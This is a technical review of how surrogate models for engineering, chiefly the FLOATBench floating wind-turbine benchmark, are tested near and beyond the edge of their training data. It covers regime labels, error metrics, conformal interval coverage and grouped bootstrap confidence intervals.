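   If $\hat{d}(x) \leq 0.5$, label the point "in-train". Otherwise label it "interpolation".

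4. Draw an alpha shape, a kind of outline, around the training points. Relabel every test point outside it as "extrapolation", except those within a tiny numerical tolerance of the boundary.

Despite its name, an in-train point belongs to the test set. It merely lies very close to a training point.

Suppose the training values of a single input are 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Each value's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so the spacing is 1. With one input, standardising would change nothing because dividing by $s$ only cancels the units. The outline is the range from 4 to 10.

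| Test value | Distance in spacings | Inside 4 to 10? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 0.3 | yes | in-train |
| 7 | 1 | yes | interpolation |
| 11 | 1 | no | extrapolation |
| 10.3 | 0.3 | no | extrapolation |

The values 7 and 11 are equally far from the training data, and only the outline distinguishes them. Step 3 labels the value 10.3 as in-train, but step 4 overrides that label.

The algorithm uses one mean spacing for all the data, so a label also depends on how dense the data are locally. The mean spacing of FLOATBench's training winds is 0.099 standard deviations, but a quarter of the points have a neighbour within 0.056 and a tenth have none within 0.171. A test point halfway between two neighbours 0.056 apart is 0.28 mean spacings from each and is labelled in-train, while one halfway between neighbours 0.171 apart is 0.86 mean spacings from each and is labelled interpolation.

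### Alpha shapes and convex hulls

Step 4 could use the convex hull, which *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) uses to stop an optimiser from extrapolating. But the hull includes any holes and dents in the data, which an alpha shape can leave out.

The library alphashape builds an alpha shape by joining the data points into triangles so that the circle through each triangle's corners contains no other data point. It then keeps only the triangles whose circle has a radius below $1/\alpha$. Triangles that span an empty area have large circles, so raising $\alpha$ removes them first. With $\alpha = 0$, all the triangles remain and together fill the convex hull.

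An example in alphashape's *Alpha Shape Toolbox* has eight points: the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, and four points inside it, each a quarter of the way across from the middle of a side.

| $\alpha$ | Radius limit | Resulting shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the whole square |
| 2 | 0.5 | a four-pointed star, dented on every side |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | a small inner square, without the corners |
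| 5 | 0.2 | nothing |

A test point just inside the middle of one side would count as interpolation under the convex hull but as extrapolation with $\alpha = 2$. If $\alpha$ is too large, the shape excludes some of the training points.

FLOATBench uses $\alpha = 0.1$. In alphashape's convention, that sets a radius limit of 10 standardised units, while the data probably span only about four. Only extremely flat triangles along the edge exceed this limit. A circle of radius 10 resting on two points one unit apart dips only 0.0125 units below the line between them, or 0.2 units if the points are four units apart. The outline is therefore almost exactly the convex hull.

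Another library, AlphaShapes.jl, uses the opposite convention, in which $\alpha$ is the radius limit itself. A limit of 0.1 would be about as small as the mean spacing of the training winds, and the shape would break into pieces. The training speeds on either side of a withheld inner level are about a third of a standard deviation apart, and any triangle spanning that gap has a circumscribed circle with a radius of at least 0.16. The algorithm would therefore label nearly every withheld wind as extrapolation, including those in the middle of the range.

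FLOATBench's label counts fit the first convention. It withholds four wind speeds with six gust patterns each, which makes 24 wind records. The row counts for each regime imply that 3 of these records are in-train, 10 are interpolation and 11 are extrapolation. Twelve of the 24 come from the lowest and highest speeds, so a convex hull would also label about 11 as extrapolation.

The alpha shape therefore makes little difference in FLOATBench, and a test point in a large hole inside the envelope would still count as interpolation. To exclude such holes, developers need a radius limit of a few times the spacing between data points, but a single limit works poorly for unevenly spaced data. Sharifi, Larraona and Rivas (2026) instead scale $\alpha$ to the local resolution of the data when they reconstruct the outlines of flow domains from scattered simulation points.

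### Nine joint regimes

Ribeiro and colleagues drew two hulls in two dimensions each rather than one hull in all four. Hulls become less useful as dimensions are added, because the number of points needed to fill them out grows exponentially, according to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025). The computation grows too. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses one response, which is to enlarge the hull. Another is to label small groups of inputs separately, which also shows which group is out of range.

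Each test point gets one of three wind labels and one of three wave labels, which puts it in one of nine joint regimes. The table shows the percentage of FLOATBench's 142,200 test rows per tower in each regime.

| | Waves in-train | Waves interpolation | Waves extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind in-train** | 15.9 | 26.3 | 36.2 |
| **Wind interpolation** | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| **Wind extrapolation** | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

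A random split with the same number of test rows fills only two of the nine cells. Of those rows, 86 per cent are in-train for both wind and waves, and the rest are in-train for wind and interpolation for waves.

The bottom right cell, where both wind and waves lie outside the training data, has 7,620 rows. These rows come from 254 simulations of 30 rows each, and the simulations share at most 11 different wind records. An error figure for this regime is therefore based on far fewer independent winds than rows.

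Labelling each variable separately cannot detect a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the training data pair winds of 4, 5 and 6 metres per second only with waves of 1 metre, and winds of 8, 9 and 10 only with waves of 3 metres. A test condition with a wind of 5 metres per second and waves of 3 metres is labelled in-train for both variables, since each value appears in the training data. But the pair lies outside the convex hull of the training pairs, and the training data contain no example of high waves in a light wind. Swell from a distant storm can produce this condition at sea.

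This affects the top left cell of the FLOATBench table. No test condition appears in training, so all 22,560 rows in that cell combine a wind and a sea that each closely resemble training examples but never occurred together in training. The matching sea may come from a neighbouring wind speed, which would make the new combination harmless, or from a very different one. Developers could separate these cases by also computing $\hat{d}(x)$ on all four inputs together and flagging the points that are in-train on both labels but far from any joint training example. A distance is still usable in four dimensions, even where a hull is too sparse.

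### Grouping, training size and distance

Developers have to keep related rows on the same side of the split, whichever construction they choose. A cut-off on wind speed does this automatically for repeated runs at one speed, but a random choice of test cases within the training range does not. In the wake data of *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, each case combines an inflow speed with a schedule for ramping it up, and a randomly chosen test case shares its schedule with training cases at other speeds. Developers who expect new schedules in use would have to withhold whole schedules, much as Nanini and colleagues withheld whole trajectories. The right grouping can also differ between stages of a project. When Ribeiro and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for tuning, they grouped rows only by simulation, so other runs with the same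 wind and sea conditions could remain in the training part.

The random and regime-aware splits also need training sets of equal size, because otherwise the model in the regime-aware test may do worse simply from having less data. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 designs in both splits, and the two FLOATBench splits have the same number of training rows. However, a thousand designs from the inner 60 per cent are packed more densely than a thousand from the full set, so the surrogate may be more accurate in that inner region than it would be in normal use. Liu and colleagues also trained on sets of six sizes, from 125 to 1,000 designs, with the same test set, which shows how much the error depends on the amount of data.

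Developers must also decide how far beyond the training data to test, and studies that report "extrapolation" differ widely on this. FLOATBench's highest wind speed is one level above the training data, or about 1 metre per second, which is roughly 5 per cent of the training range's width. In the concrete study, the withheld speed of 200 metres per second is 35 above the training range, or 54 per cent of the range's width of 65. Good results at 5 per cent imply little about results at 54 per cent. Designers who intend to use a surrogate 3 metres per second beyond its data should withhold at least the top three speeds in a test, even though this leaves less data for training.

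Testing at several distances from the training data is more informative than testing at one. *PDEInvBench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that infer physical parameters from simulated fields, has one test set inside the training distribution and two at different levels of extrapolation. For flow through porous material, it calculates the fraction of each material map that takes the maximum value. Maps whose fraction is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average go into the extreme set, which would hold about 13 per cent of the maps if the fractions were normally distributed. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) describes software that can retrain a surrogate on simulations cut off at earlier and earlier times and plot the error for each. A designer can read from this plot how far past the edge of the data the error stays acceptable.

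## Which measurements show whether a model is reliable near the boundary?

A regime-aware split groups test cases by where they lie relative to the training data. Developers still have to choose a score to summarize the errors in each regime, and that choice can determine which model looks best. Some common scores look good even when a model fails at the edge, and others look poor where its predictions are good.

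### Relative L2, mean relative and maximum error

Ribeiro and colleagues rank models by relative $L^2$ error, compare regimes by mean relative error (MRE), and also report the maximum error. For $N$ test cases with true values $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$, the formulas are

$$\text{Rel}\,L^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}}, \qquad \text{MRE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{|y_i|}, \qquad \text{MaxErr} = \max_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

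Suppose a test set has three cases, with true values of 1, 10 and 100. Model A predicts 2, 10 and 100, and model B predicts 1, 10 and 90.

| Model | Relative $L^2$ error | MRE | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong on the smallest value | 1.0% | 33.3% | 1 |
| B, wrong on the largest value | 10.0% | 3.3% | 10 |

Relative $L^2$ error mostly reflects accuracy on large true values, which dominate both sums in the formula. If fatigue damage is small in light winds, a model could fail at the lower edge of the wind range and its score would hardly change. The MRE would reveal that failure because it gives every case the same weight. The maximum error depends only on the worst case, so a model scores well if it makes no very large errors. It tends to rise with the number of cases, so a large regime will often look worse than a small one.

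*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* uses the 99th percentile of the error instead of the maximum, arguing that tuning for the lowest maximum would focus on rare failures and make most predictions less accurate. This assumes that a simulator can take over when the surrogate is uncertain. Without that fallback, rare failures matter more, and developers should report the maximum too.

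The size of an error also depends on the scale of the output. Ribeiro and colleagues measure error on the cube root of fatigue damage, which is proportional to an equivalent load. A prediction that is 10 per cent too high on that scale is about 33 per cent too high in damage.

### True values near zero

A small error becomes a large relative error when the true value is close to zero. Suppose a model is off by 0.01 in each of 100 cases. If the true value is 1 in 99 of them and 0.001 in the last, the relative error is 1 per cent in each of the 99 and 1,000 per cent in the last. The mean relative error (MRE) is then about 11 per cent, almost all of it from one case that may have no practical importance.

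Relative error is also lopsided. A prediction ten times too high has an error of 900 per cent, while one ten times too low has an error of 90 per cent, and no positive prediction that is too low can reach 100 per cent. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* deals with chemical abundances that span up to 30 orders of magnitude, and measures errors on a logarithmic scale instead:

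$$\text{log error} = |\log_{10}\hat{y} - \log_{10} y|$$

Both tenfold mistakes have a log error of 1. On one of the paper's data sets, two surrogates had median relative errors of 99.9 and 100.0 per cent, which makes them look equally bad. But their mean log errors were 1.64 and 1.92, equivalent to errors by factors of about 44 and 83.

The log error is defined only for positive values, so it does not suit an output that can change sign. Developers sometimes set a minimum for the denominator of the relative error instead. This keeps the score stable but discounts errors on every value whose magnitude is below the minimum, so the minimum should reflect the magnitude below which values stop mattering to the designer.

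### How an average hides the hardest regime

In FLOATBench, 5.36 per cent of the test rows lie in the hardest regime, where both wind and waves are outside the training data. Suppose model C has an MRE of 40 per cent there and 5 per cent everywhere else, while model D has 7 per cent everywhere. C's average is

$$0.9464 \times 5\% + 0.0536 \times 40\% \approx 6.9\%$$

C beats D overall, although C's error in the hardest regime is almost six times as large. D would beat C if that regime made up more than 5.7 per cent of the rows. The regime's share of the rows depends on which grid levels the developers withheld, and it may not match how often a turbine operates in such weather.

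Relative $L^2$ error combines regimes differently. Squaring the formula and grouping the terms by regime $r$ gives

$$(\text{Rel}\,L^2)^2 = \sum_r w_r\,(\text{Rel}\,L^2_r)^2, \qquad w_r = \frac{\sum_{i \in r} y_i^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

The weight $w_r$ depends on the size of the true values as well as the number of rows. If all true values are equal and every error in a regime is the same percentage, C scores 10.5 per cent and does worse than D, because squaring emphasises C's large errors. If the true values in the hardest regime are half as large as elsewhere, C scores 6.9 per cent and again does better than D.

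The simplest remedy is to report the error for each regime and also the highest of these, the worst-regime error. The worst-regime error is 40 per cent for C and 7 per cent for D. When some regimes have few cases, it is likely to be too high because it is the largest of several noisy estimates. Developers should therefore report the number of independent simulations beside each regime's error.

### R squared in a narrow regime

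The score $R^2$ compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant prediction equal to the average true value, $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The denominator of $R^2$ measures how much the true values vary within the test set, and a single regime may contain little variation. Suppose the five true values in a regime are 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4, and the model overpredicts each by 0.3. The squared errors add up to 0.45 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.10, so $R^2 = 1 - 4.5 = -3.5$. The relative error is only about 3 per cent, although an $R^2$ this low suggests that the model has failed completely.

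In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhang (2026) rebuilt a published surrogate for microfluidic chips, which make droplets in channels a fraction of a millimetre wide. The surrogate is an ensemble of decision trees that predicts droplet diameter from the channel shape, flow rates and fluid properties. Its training data were 868 rows of a public table of experiments. The table below gives its errors on 64 rows from four other publications.

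| Source | Rows | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (µm) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galogahi | 24 | 8.35% | 10.95 | 0.812 |
| Lashkaripour | 20 | 8.78% | 3.77 | 0.724 |
| Roumpea | 14 | 16.29% | 28.08 | 0.272 |
| Mazutis | 6 | 19.41% | 8.53 | −10.18 |
| All four | 64 | 11.26% | 12.23 | 0.917 |

The Mazutis rows have an $R^2$ of −10.18 because their diameters span a very narrow range. The $R^2$ on the Roumpea rows is positive, even though the surrogate's relative error there is not much lower and its absolute error is three times as large. The $R^2$ for all 64 rows pooled is higher than for any single source because the sources differ in typical droplet size, which enlarges the denominator of $R^2$. A high $R^2$ over all regimes together is therefore weak evidence of accuracy within any one of them.

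### Degradation ratios

A degradation ratio divides the error outside the training conditions by the error inside them. On 15 random splits of the 868 rows, Zhang's surrogate had a mean relative error of 5.27 per cent, but 99.5 per cent of the test geometries also appeared in training. The same 15 fitted models averaged 10.97 per cent on the outside sources, a ratio of 2.1. When Zhang kept all rows with the same channel geometry on one side of the split, the error was 11.69 per cent. Such a grouped split of the original table would thus have given developers a fair idea of the error on other laboratories' devices.

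Zhang then ran a stricter test on a second table of experiments. Before fitting anything, a program set aside all 87 rows with one surfactant, a soap-like additive called Triton X-100, and hid their measured diameters until the predictions were final. The surrogate's error on these rows was 19.84 per cent. After the diameters were revealed, Zhang computed a reference error by leaving out each of the five other surfactant groups in turn. The average was 7.85 per cent, so the error for Triton X-100 was about 2.5 times as large. All 87 rows lay within the training range of every input, so checking those ranges did not reveal the problem. The surrogate failed because the relationship between the inputs and the diameter changed with the surfactant.

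A low ratio of outside to inside error can result from a high error inside the training conditions. In another comparison, Zhang trained on slightly less data and tested several kinds of model on the outside sources. The error for an average of five neural networks rose from 14.46 per cent inside to 17.80 per cent outside, a ratio of 1.23. The error for the decision trees rose from 6.71 to 11.66 per cent, a ratio of 1.74. The networks have the better ratio, but a designer would prefer the trees in both cases because their error is lower. Developers should report both errors beside the ratio.

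There is also no standard ratio by which to multiply a random-split score. Before downloading three more tables, Zhang registered a prediction that new fluids, devices and laboratories would raise the error by a factor of 2.2 to 3.0, but none of the results fell in that range. The ratio was about 5 for two new devices. In a table compiled from many laboratories, new conditions gave ratios below 1, but the reference error was already 41 per cent.

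### Rank shift

Rank shift is a change in which model scores best when the test regime changes. Spearman's rank correlation measures it across a whole set of models. If $d_j$ is the difference between model $j$'s ranks on two tests of $m$ models, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. Zhang tested six models on the surfactant data, first with random splits and then by leaving out one surfactant group at a time.

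| Model | Error on random splits (rank) | Error on withheld surfactants (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 3.65% (1) | 16.60% (4) |
| Boosted trees | 3.91% (2) | 10.24% (3) |
| Five neural networks, averaged | 5.12% (3) | 20.89% (5) |
| Random forest | 5.32% (4) | 9.07% (1) |
| Single neural network | 5.35% (5) | 21.16% (6) |
| Quantile forest | 6.39% (6) | 9.85% (2) |

The squared rank differences add up to 40, so $\rho = 1 - 240/210 \approx -0.14$. The random-split ranking did not help in choosing a model for a new surfactant. But with only six models, even unrelated rankings often have sizeable correlations in either direction. In Zhang's registered follow-up, which is better evidence, six new comparisons on the three further tables gave correlations between −0.77 and 0.37, four of them negative.

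A rank correlation also treats a swap between two models with nearly equal errors like any other swap. The errors of the random forest and the single neural network differ by 0.03 percentage points on random splits, so their order there means little. The errors themselves are more informative. Withholding a surfactant added 13 percentage points to the error of the Gaussian process and less than 4 to that of the random forest.

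### Error against distance

Plotting error against distance from the training data avoids having to class each test point as simply inside or outside. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) measures distance as a fraction of the training range. For example, if the training data covered wind speeds from 5 to 20 metres per second, a test at 23 would be beyond the edge by 20 per cent of that range. The study moves each of five parameters outwards separately to show which one increases the surrogate's error most.

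Such curves often rise. In *GeoQ* (2026), a network trained on a wavy one-dimensional function between 0.25 and 0.75 has a small error inside that interval, but the error grows rapidly near the ends. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) plots errors against distance from the centre of the training data and against the local density of training points. The errors are larger at greater distances and lower densities.

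An apparent exception from laser fusion involves little real extrapolation. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) reports that a surrogate's error grew only mildly as newly generated laser pulses moved away from the training pulses. But the generated pulses were on average slightly closer to the training data than ordinary held-out pulses were.

The choice of error measure can also create a trend. On the 64 outside rows, Zhang found a rank correlation of 0.72 between distance and absolute error, but only 0.22 between distance and relative error. All the rows beyond Zhang's distance threshold came from the Galogahi and Roumpea sources. Their errors imply typical droplet diameters of roughly 130 and 170 micrometres, against about 45 for the other two sources. Larger droplets tend to have larger absolute errors. The correlation between distance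 and relative error was 0.79 within one source and negative within two others. A curve that mixes sources may therefore reflect the differences between them more than the effect of distance, so developers should draw a separate curve for each source.

### Coverage and conformal intervals

Many surrogates give an interval as well as a single prediction. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals $[l(x_i), u(x_i)]$:

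$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\,l(x_i) \leq y_i \leq u(x_i)\,\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A 90 per cent interval should have a coverage of about 0.9. Enormous intervals easily achieve high coverage, so developers need to report the width too.

Conformal prediction can build such intervals for any model. In its simplest form, developers keep a calibration set out of training and list the model's absolute errors on it from smallest to largest. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, they add the 90th error on the list to each new prediction and subtract it from the prediction to get the two ends of the interval.

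The guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. When the new case's error is ranked by size with the 99 calibration errors, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

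A random split makes the cases exchangeable if the rows are independent, but a regime-aware split deliberately breaks that exchangeability. If errors are typically larger beyond the edge of the training data, a new error there is likely to exceed most of the calibration errors. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, doubling their spread reduces the coverage of a 90 per cent interval to 59 per cent, and tripling it reduces coverage to 42 per cent.

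Even with exchangeable data, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over all test cases. With test cases split between regimes as in FLOATBench, coverage of 37 per cent in the hardest regime and 93 per cent elsewhere would average 90 per cent. Developers therefore need to measure coverage, as well as error, separately for each regime.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested twelve interval methods on seven engineering data sets with a target coverage of 95 per cent. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of cases in every data set. The hardest tests included concrete older than any in the training data and ship speeds above the training range. In these tests, the average coverage of the eleven methods that always give an interval fell to between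 40 and 75 per cent. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range, much as the trees' predictions do. Some Gaussian process intervals reached full coverage by becoming twice as wide as the whole range of the output.

In *SteelAgent* (2026), 90 per cent intervals for the tensile strength of steel covered between 37.6 and 91.0 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. Coverage was lowest when an entire data source was withheld. The average interval width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals, so it gave little indication of the differences in coverage.

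Zhang's results for droplets are similar. The nominal 90 per cent intervals covered 91.0 per cent of rows on random splits but 55.1 per cent of rows from outside publications, even though their average width grew from 29 to 37 micrometres. On the sealed surfactant, the 90 per cent intervals covered 44.8 per cent of rows.

A third test by Zhang shows why coverage should be reported with interval width. A surrogate for the size of liposomes, fatty capsules used to carry drugs, was trained on one laboratory's data and tested on 57 results from another. Its average error was 240 per cent, and 22 of the predicted diameters were negative. Coverage was still 71.9 per cent, higher than for either outside set of droplets, but the intervals averaged 688 nanometres wide, while the median liposome measured 99 nanometres.

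### Attempts to repair the intervals

One way to improve the intervals is to calibrate them on whole groups that the model has not trained on, so that the calibration errors resemble errors on new devices. In a repeat of the droplet experiment, Zhang calibrated the intervals on withheld channel geometries instead of random rows. Coverage of measurements from the outside publications rose from 52.1 to 84.8 per cent, and the average interval width rose from 34 to 90 micrometres. The new intervals reflect the model's actual error much better, but many would be too wide for choosing a design.

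Another repair gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs resemble the new ones. In theory, it works if the inputs change but their relationship to the output does not, and if the calibration set contains suitable cases. On the outside publications, every interval that Zhang built this way was infinitely wide, so coverage was 100 per cent but the intervals gave no information about the output. The weighted method that Lawal and colleagues tested gave no answer for 85 per cent of the cases in the hardest tests. This share was the same with the exact weights, so the cause was a shortage of relevant calibration data rather than poor estimates of the weights. On the few concrete cases that the method did answer, its coverage was only 67 per cent.

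*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) groups test cases by their distance from the training data and finds that intervals are wider in the farther groups, while coverage stays roughly constant. Plotting coverage and interval width against distance shows a designer where the intervals become too wide to use.

### Confidence intervals must resample whole simulations

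A score is uncertain because another test set would give a different score. Developers often estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of these scores form a confidence interval.

This works only if the units they draw are independent. The 30 rows of a FLOATBench simulation share the same wind and waves. Ribeiro and colleagues call them strongly correlated, but their bootstrap draws single rows, so it treats 30 related errors as 30 separate pieces of evidence. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the effect, called the design effect:

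$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_c$$

Here $m$ is the number of rows in a group and $\rho_c$ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With 30 rows per group and a correlation of 0.8, for example, the design effect is about 24. The true variance of an average error is therefore about 24 times the row bootstrap's estimate, and the bootstrap's confidence interval should be about five times as wide.

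The remedy is to draw whole simulations with replacement and keep all 30 rows of each. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does the same with patients, because images of one patient share anatomy and disease. If several simulations share a condition or a wind record, developers should draw them together as one group. When the errors for individual rows are no longer available, developers can at least calculate the interval using the number of groups, rather than rows, as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, bases one interval on 52 prompts rather than the 670 answers to them.

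Grouped resampling cannot make up for having too few groups. FLOATBench's hardest regime has at most 11 different wind records, so bootstrapping them gives only a rough interval. Zhang likewise considers four outside publications and six surfactant groups too few to support conclusions about droplet experiments in general.

To compare two models, developers should score both on the same resampled simulations and calculate the difference each time. Some simulations are hard for every model, and this variation largely cancels in the difference. Two models can therefore have overlapping confidence intervals even though one is clearly better. Accounting for groups of related test cases can weaken the evidence for an apparent lead. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, which used a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, accounting for subject made it harder to tell apart the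 models in three neighbouring pairs among the ten best.

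## What changed when the same wind-turbine surrogates were tested under both splits?

In FLOATBench, switching from a random to a regime-aware split raised the lowest overall error by a factor of 1.7 on two towers and 3.3 on a third. Under both splits, a weighted average of several surrogates had the lowest overall error. But where both wind and waves lay outside the training data, simple neural networks that ranked around seventieth overall did much better than the weighted average.

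### Three towers and their fatigue damage

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated three towers for the same 22-megawatt floating turbine. The reference tower comes from a public design for a foundation fixed to the seabed and would last about nine months on a floating platform. In *FLOAT*, Ribeiro, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) redesigned it to last 25 years. The other two towers in FLOATBench are an intermediate and a final version of that redesign.

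For each simulation, the researchers convert the bending of the tower into a record of stress over ten minutes and break that record into cycles. A cycle with stress range $\Delta\sigma_i$ would crack the steel after $N_i$ repetitions, so each one uses up a fraction $1/N_i$ of the steel's life. Leaving out a correction for thick plates, the damage in condition $j$ and over the tower's lifetime is

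$$D_j = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}, \qquad N_i = \bar{a}\,(\Delta\sigma_i)^{-m}, \qquad D_{\text{life}} = \sum_j D_j\, p_j\, \frac{T}{t}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of cycles of each size, $\bar{a}$ and $m$ are constants of the steel, $p_j$ is the share of time that condition $j$ occurs, $T$ is 25 years and $t$ is ten minutes. With $m = 3$, doubling the stress multiplies the damage by eight. A tower reaches the end of its fatigue life when its total damage reaches 1.

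| | Reference tower | First redesign | Second redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (tonnes) | 1,574 | 2,899 | 2,656 |
| Diameter, base and top (m) | 10.0, 6.0 | 12.0, 6.4 | 12.0, 6.7 |
| Wall thickness, base and top (mm) | 66, 38 | 124, 43 | 118, 45 |
| Natural frequency (Hz) | 0.336 | 0.573 | 0.537 |
| 25-year damage, base and top | 32.1, 3.5 | 0.76, 1.28 | 0.78, 0.93 |

The reference tower also risks resonance, because the three blades passing it push it at about 0.35 hertz, close to the frequency at which it naturally sways. Both redesigned towers are stiff enough that their natural frequencies are much higher.

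The industry standard requires at least six simulations with different gusts for every condition. According to *FLOAT*, the standard's full grid has 266,112 conditions, which would take about 1.6 million simulations. Ribeiro and colleagues used 1,078 conditions, for a total of 19,404 simulations across the three towers. Each simulation gave the damage at 30 heights, so surrogates had 582,120 values to predict.

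### About ninety surrogates per tower

The surrogates have seven inputs: the mean and standard deviation of the wind speed, the height and period of the waves, and the height, radius and wall thickness of the tower section. They output the cube root of the damage, which is proportional to an equivalent load.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained eight families of models with AutoGluon, a library that automates choosing and combining models. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Random forests and extra trees average the predictions of many separate trees. Two families are ordinary neural networks, built with the fastai and PyTorch libraries. The last, TabM, is a neural network that averages the outputs of several sets of output layers sharing one body.

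The researchers ran two of AutoGluon's ready-made collections of settings, "best" and "extreme", for four hours each. Only "best" included the ordinary networks, and only "extreme" included TabM. Both produced weighted ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. AutoGluon sets the weights by testing the models on parts of the training data that it held back during fitting.

For each tower and split, between 82 and 96 surrogates finished within four hours. For the second redesign, 82 finished under the random split and 95 under the regime-aware split, so some models appear in only one of the rankings. Both splits had 51,840 training rows, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference in error.

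### Overall error under the two splits

The random split put no test cases in any extrapolation regime, and all the leading surrogates looked accurate under it. The table gives the scores of the surrogate with the lowest relative $L^2$ error in each test.

| Tower | Relative $L^2$, random | Relative $L^2$, regime-aware | Mean relative error, random | Mean relative error, regime-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
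| Reference | 0.019 | 0.063 | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| First redesign | 0.041 | 0.069 | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Second redesign | 0.041 | 0.070 | 3.5% | 9.3% |

The random split made the reference tower look easiest to predict, with less than half the error of the other two. Under the regime-aware split, all three towers had nearly equal errors.

On the redesigned towers, the mean relative error rose by a factor of 2.7 and the relative $L^2$ error by a factor of 1.7. Relative $L^2$ error depends mostly on the largest loads, so much of the extra mean relative error must come from rows with small loads. A minority of rows also seem to have very large relative errors. For the first redesign, the published bootstrap spread implies that the relative errors of individual rows have a mean of 9.3% and a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Under the random split, the mean was 3.5% and the standard deviation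 was 3.6 points.

### Did the random split pick the wrong model?

A weighted ensemble came first on every tower under both splits, but the random split favoured the ensemble from the extreme collection, while the regime-aware split favoured the one from the best collection. These overall rankings only partly support Ribeiro and colleagues' claim, made in a section heading, that "the wrong models win" under the random split.

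It is hard to say how much choosing the wrong ensemble increases the error. Under the regime-aware split, the extreme ensemble was outside the top ten on every tower. Judging by the tenth-place scores, its error was at least 1 per cent above the leader's on the reference tower and at least 5 per cent above on the redesigns, but it could have been much higher. Under the random split, the best ensemble came fourth, fourth and seventh, with an error between 0.3 and 5 per cent above the leader's.

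On each redesigned tower, eight of the top ten surrogates were the same under both splits, and most of them were versions of CatBoost. A developer who used the random split to choose a shortlist would therefore have chosen nearly the right models for the overall regime-aware score, though their order changed. On the reference tower, only one surrogate was in both top tens. But the regime-aware errors there were close, at 0.063 for the first-ranked model and 0.067 for the sixtieth, so a fall of fifty places may make little practical difference.

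### When both wind and waves are outside the training data

The clearest change in ranking appears within the regime-aware test, when the same trained models are compared on all rows and then only on rows where both wind and waves lie outside the training data. On those rows, one of the fastai networks had the lowest error for all three towers.

| Tower | Surrogate | Overall rank | Overall error | Double-extrapolation rank | Double-extrapolation error |
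|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Ensemble | 1 | 0.063 | 23 | at least 0.089 |
| Reference | fastai network | 79 | 0.079 | 1 | 0.054 |
| First redesign | Ensemble | 1 | 0.069 | 11 | at least 0.113 |
| First redesign | fastai network | 73 | 0.085 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Second redesign | Ensemble | 1 | 0.070 | 11 | at least 0.110 |
| Second redesign | fastai network | 69 | 0.081 | 1 | 0.073 |

The errors are relative $L^2$ errors. Ribeiro and colleagues list only the ten lowest errors in this regime. The ensemble is not among them, so its error is at least as high as the tenth. The network's error there was at least a third lower than the ensemble's, but its overall error was 25, 23 and 15 per cent higher on the three towers. A designer who expects to need predictions at the edge of the training data might well accept the higher overall error.

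The result also holds for the type of model. Ordinary neural networks made up 27 of the 95 or 96 surrogates trained on each tower, but they held all top ten places in this regime on every tower.

The ensemble's weights may explain part of its fall. AutoGluon set them using held-back parts of the training data, none of which contained the withheld winds, so even in the regime-aware experiment the ensemble was tuned for accuracy inside the training data. Holding back the outermost training winds when setting the weights might give more weight to the simple networks, but FLOATBench did not test this.

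### A lower error outside the data than inside

The winning network's error was lower in the double-extrapolation regime than overall on every tower, most clearly on the reference tower, where it was 0.054 compared with 0.079 overall. Ribeiro and colleagues still call this regime the worst case because mean relative error was highest there for all ten of the best overall surrogates on each tower.

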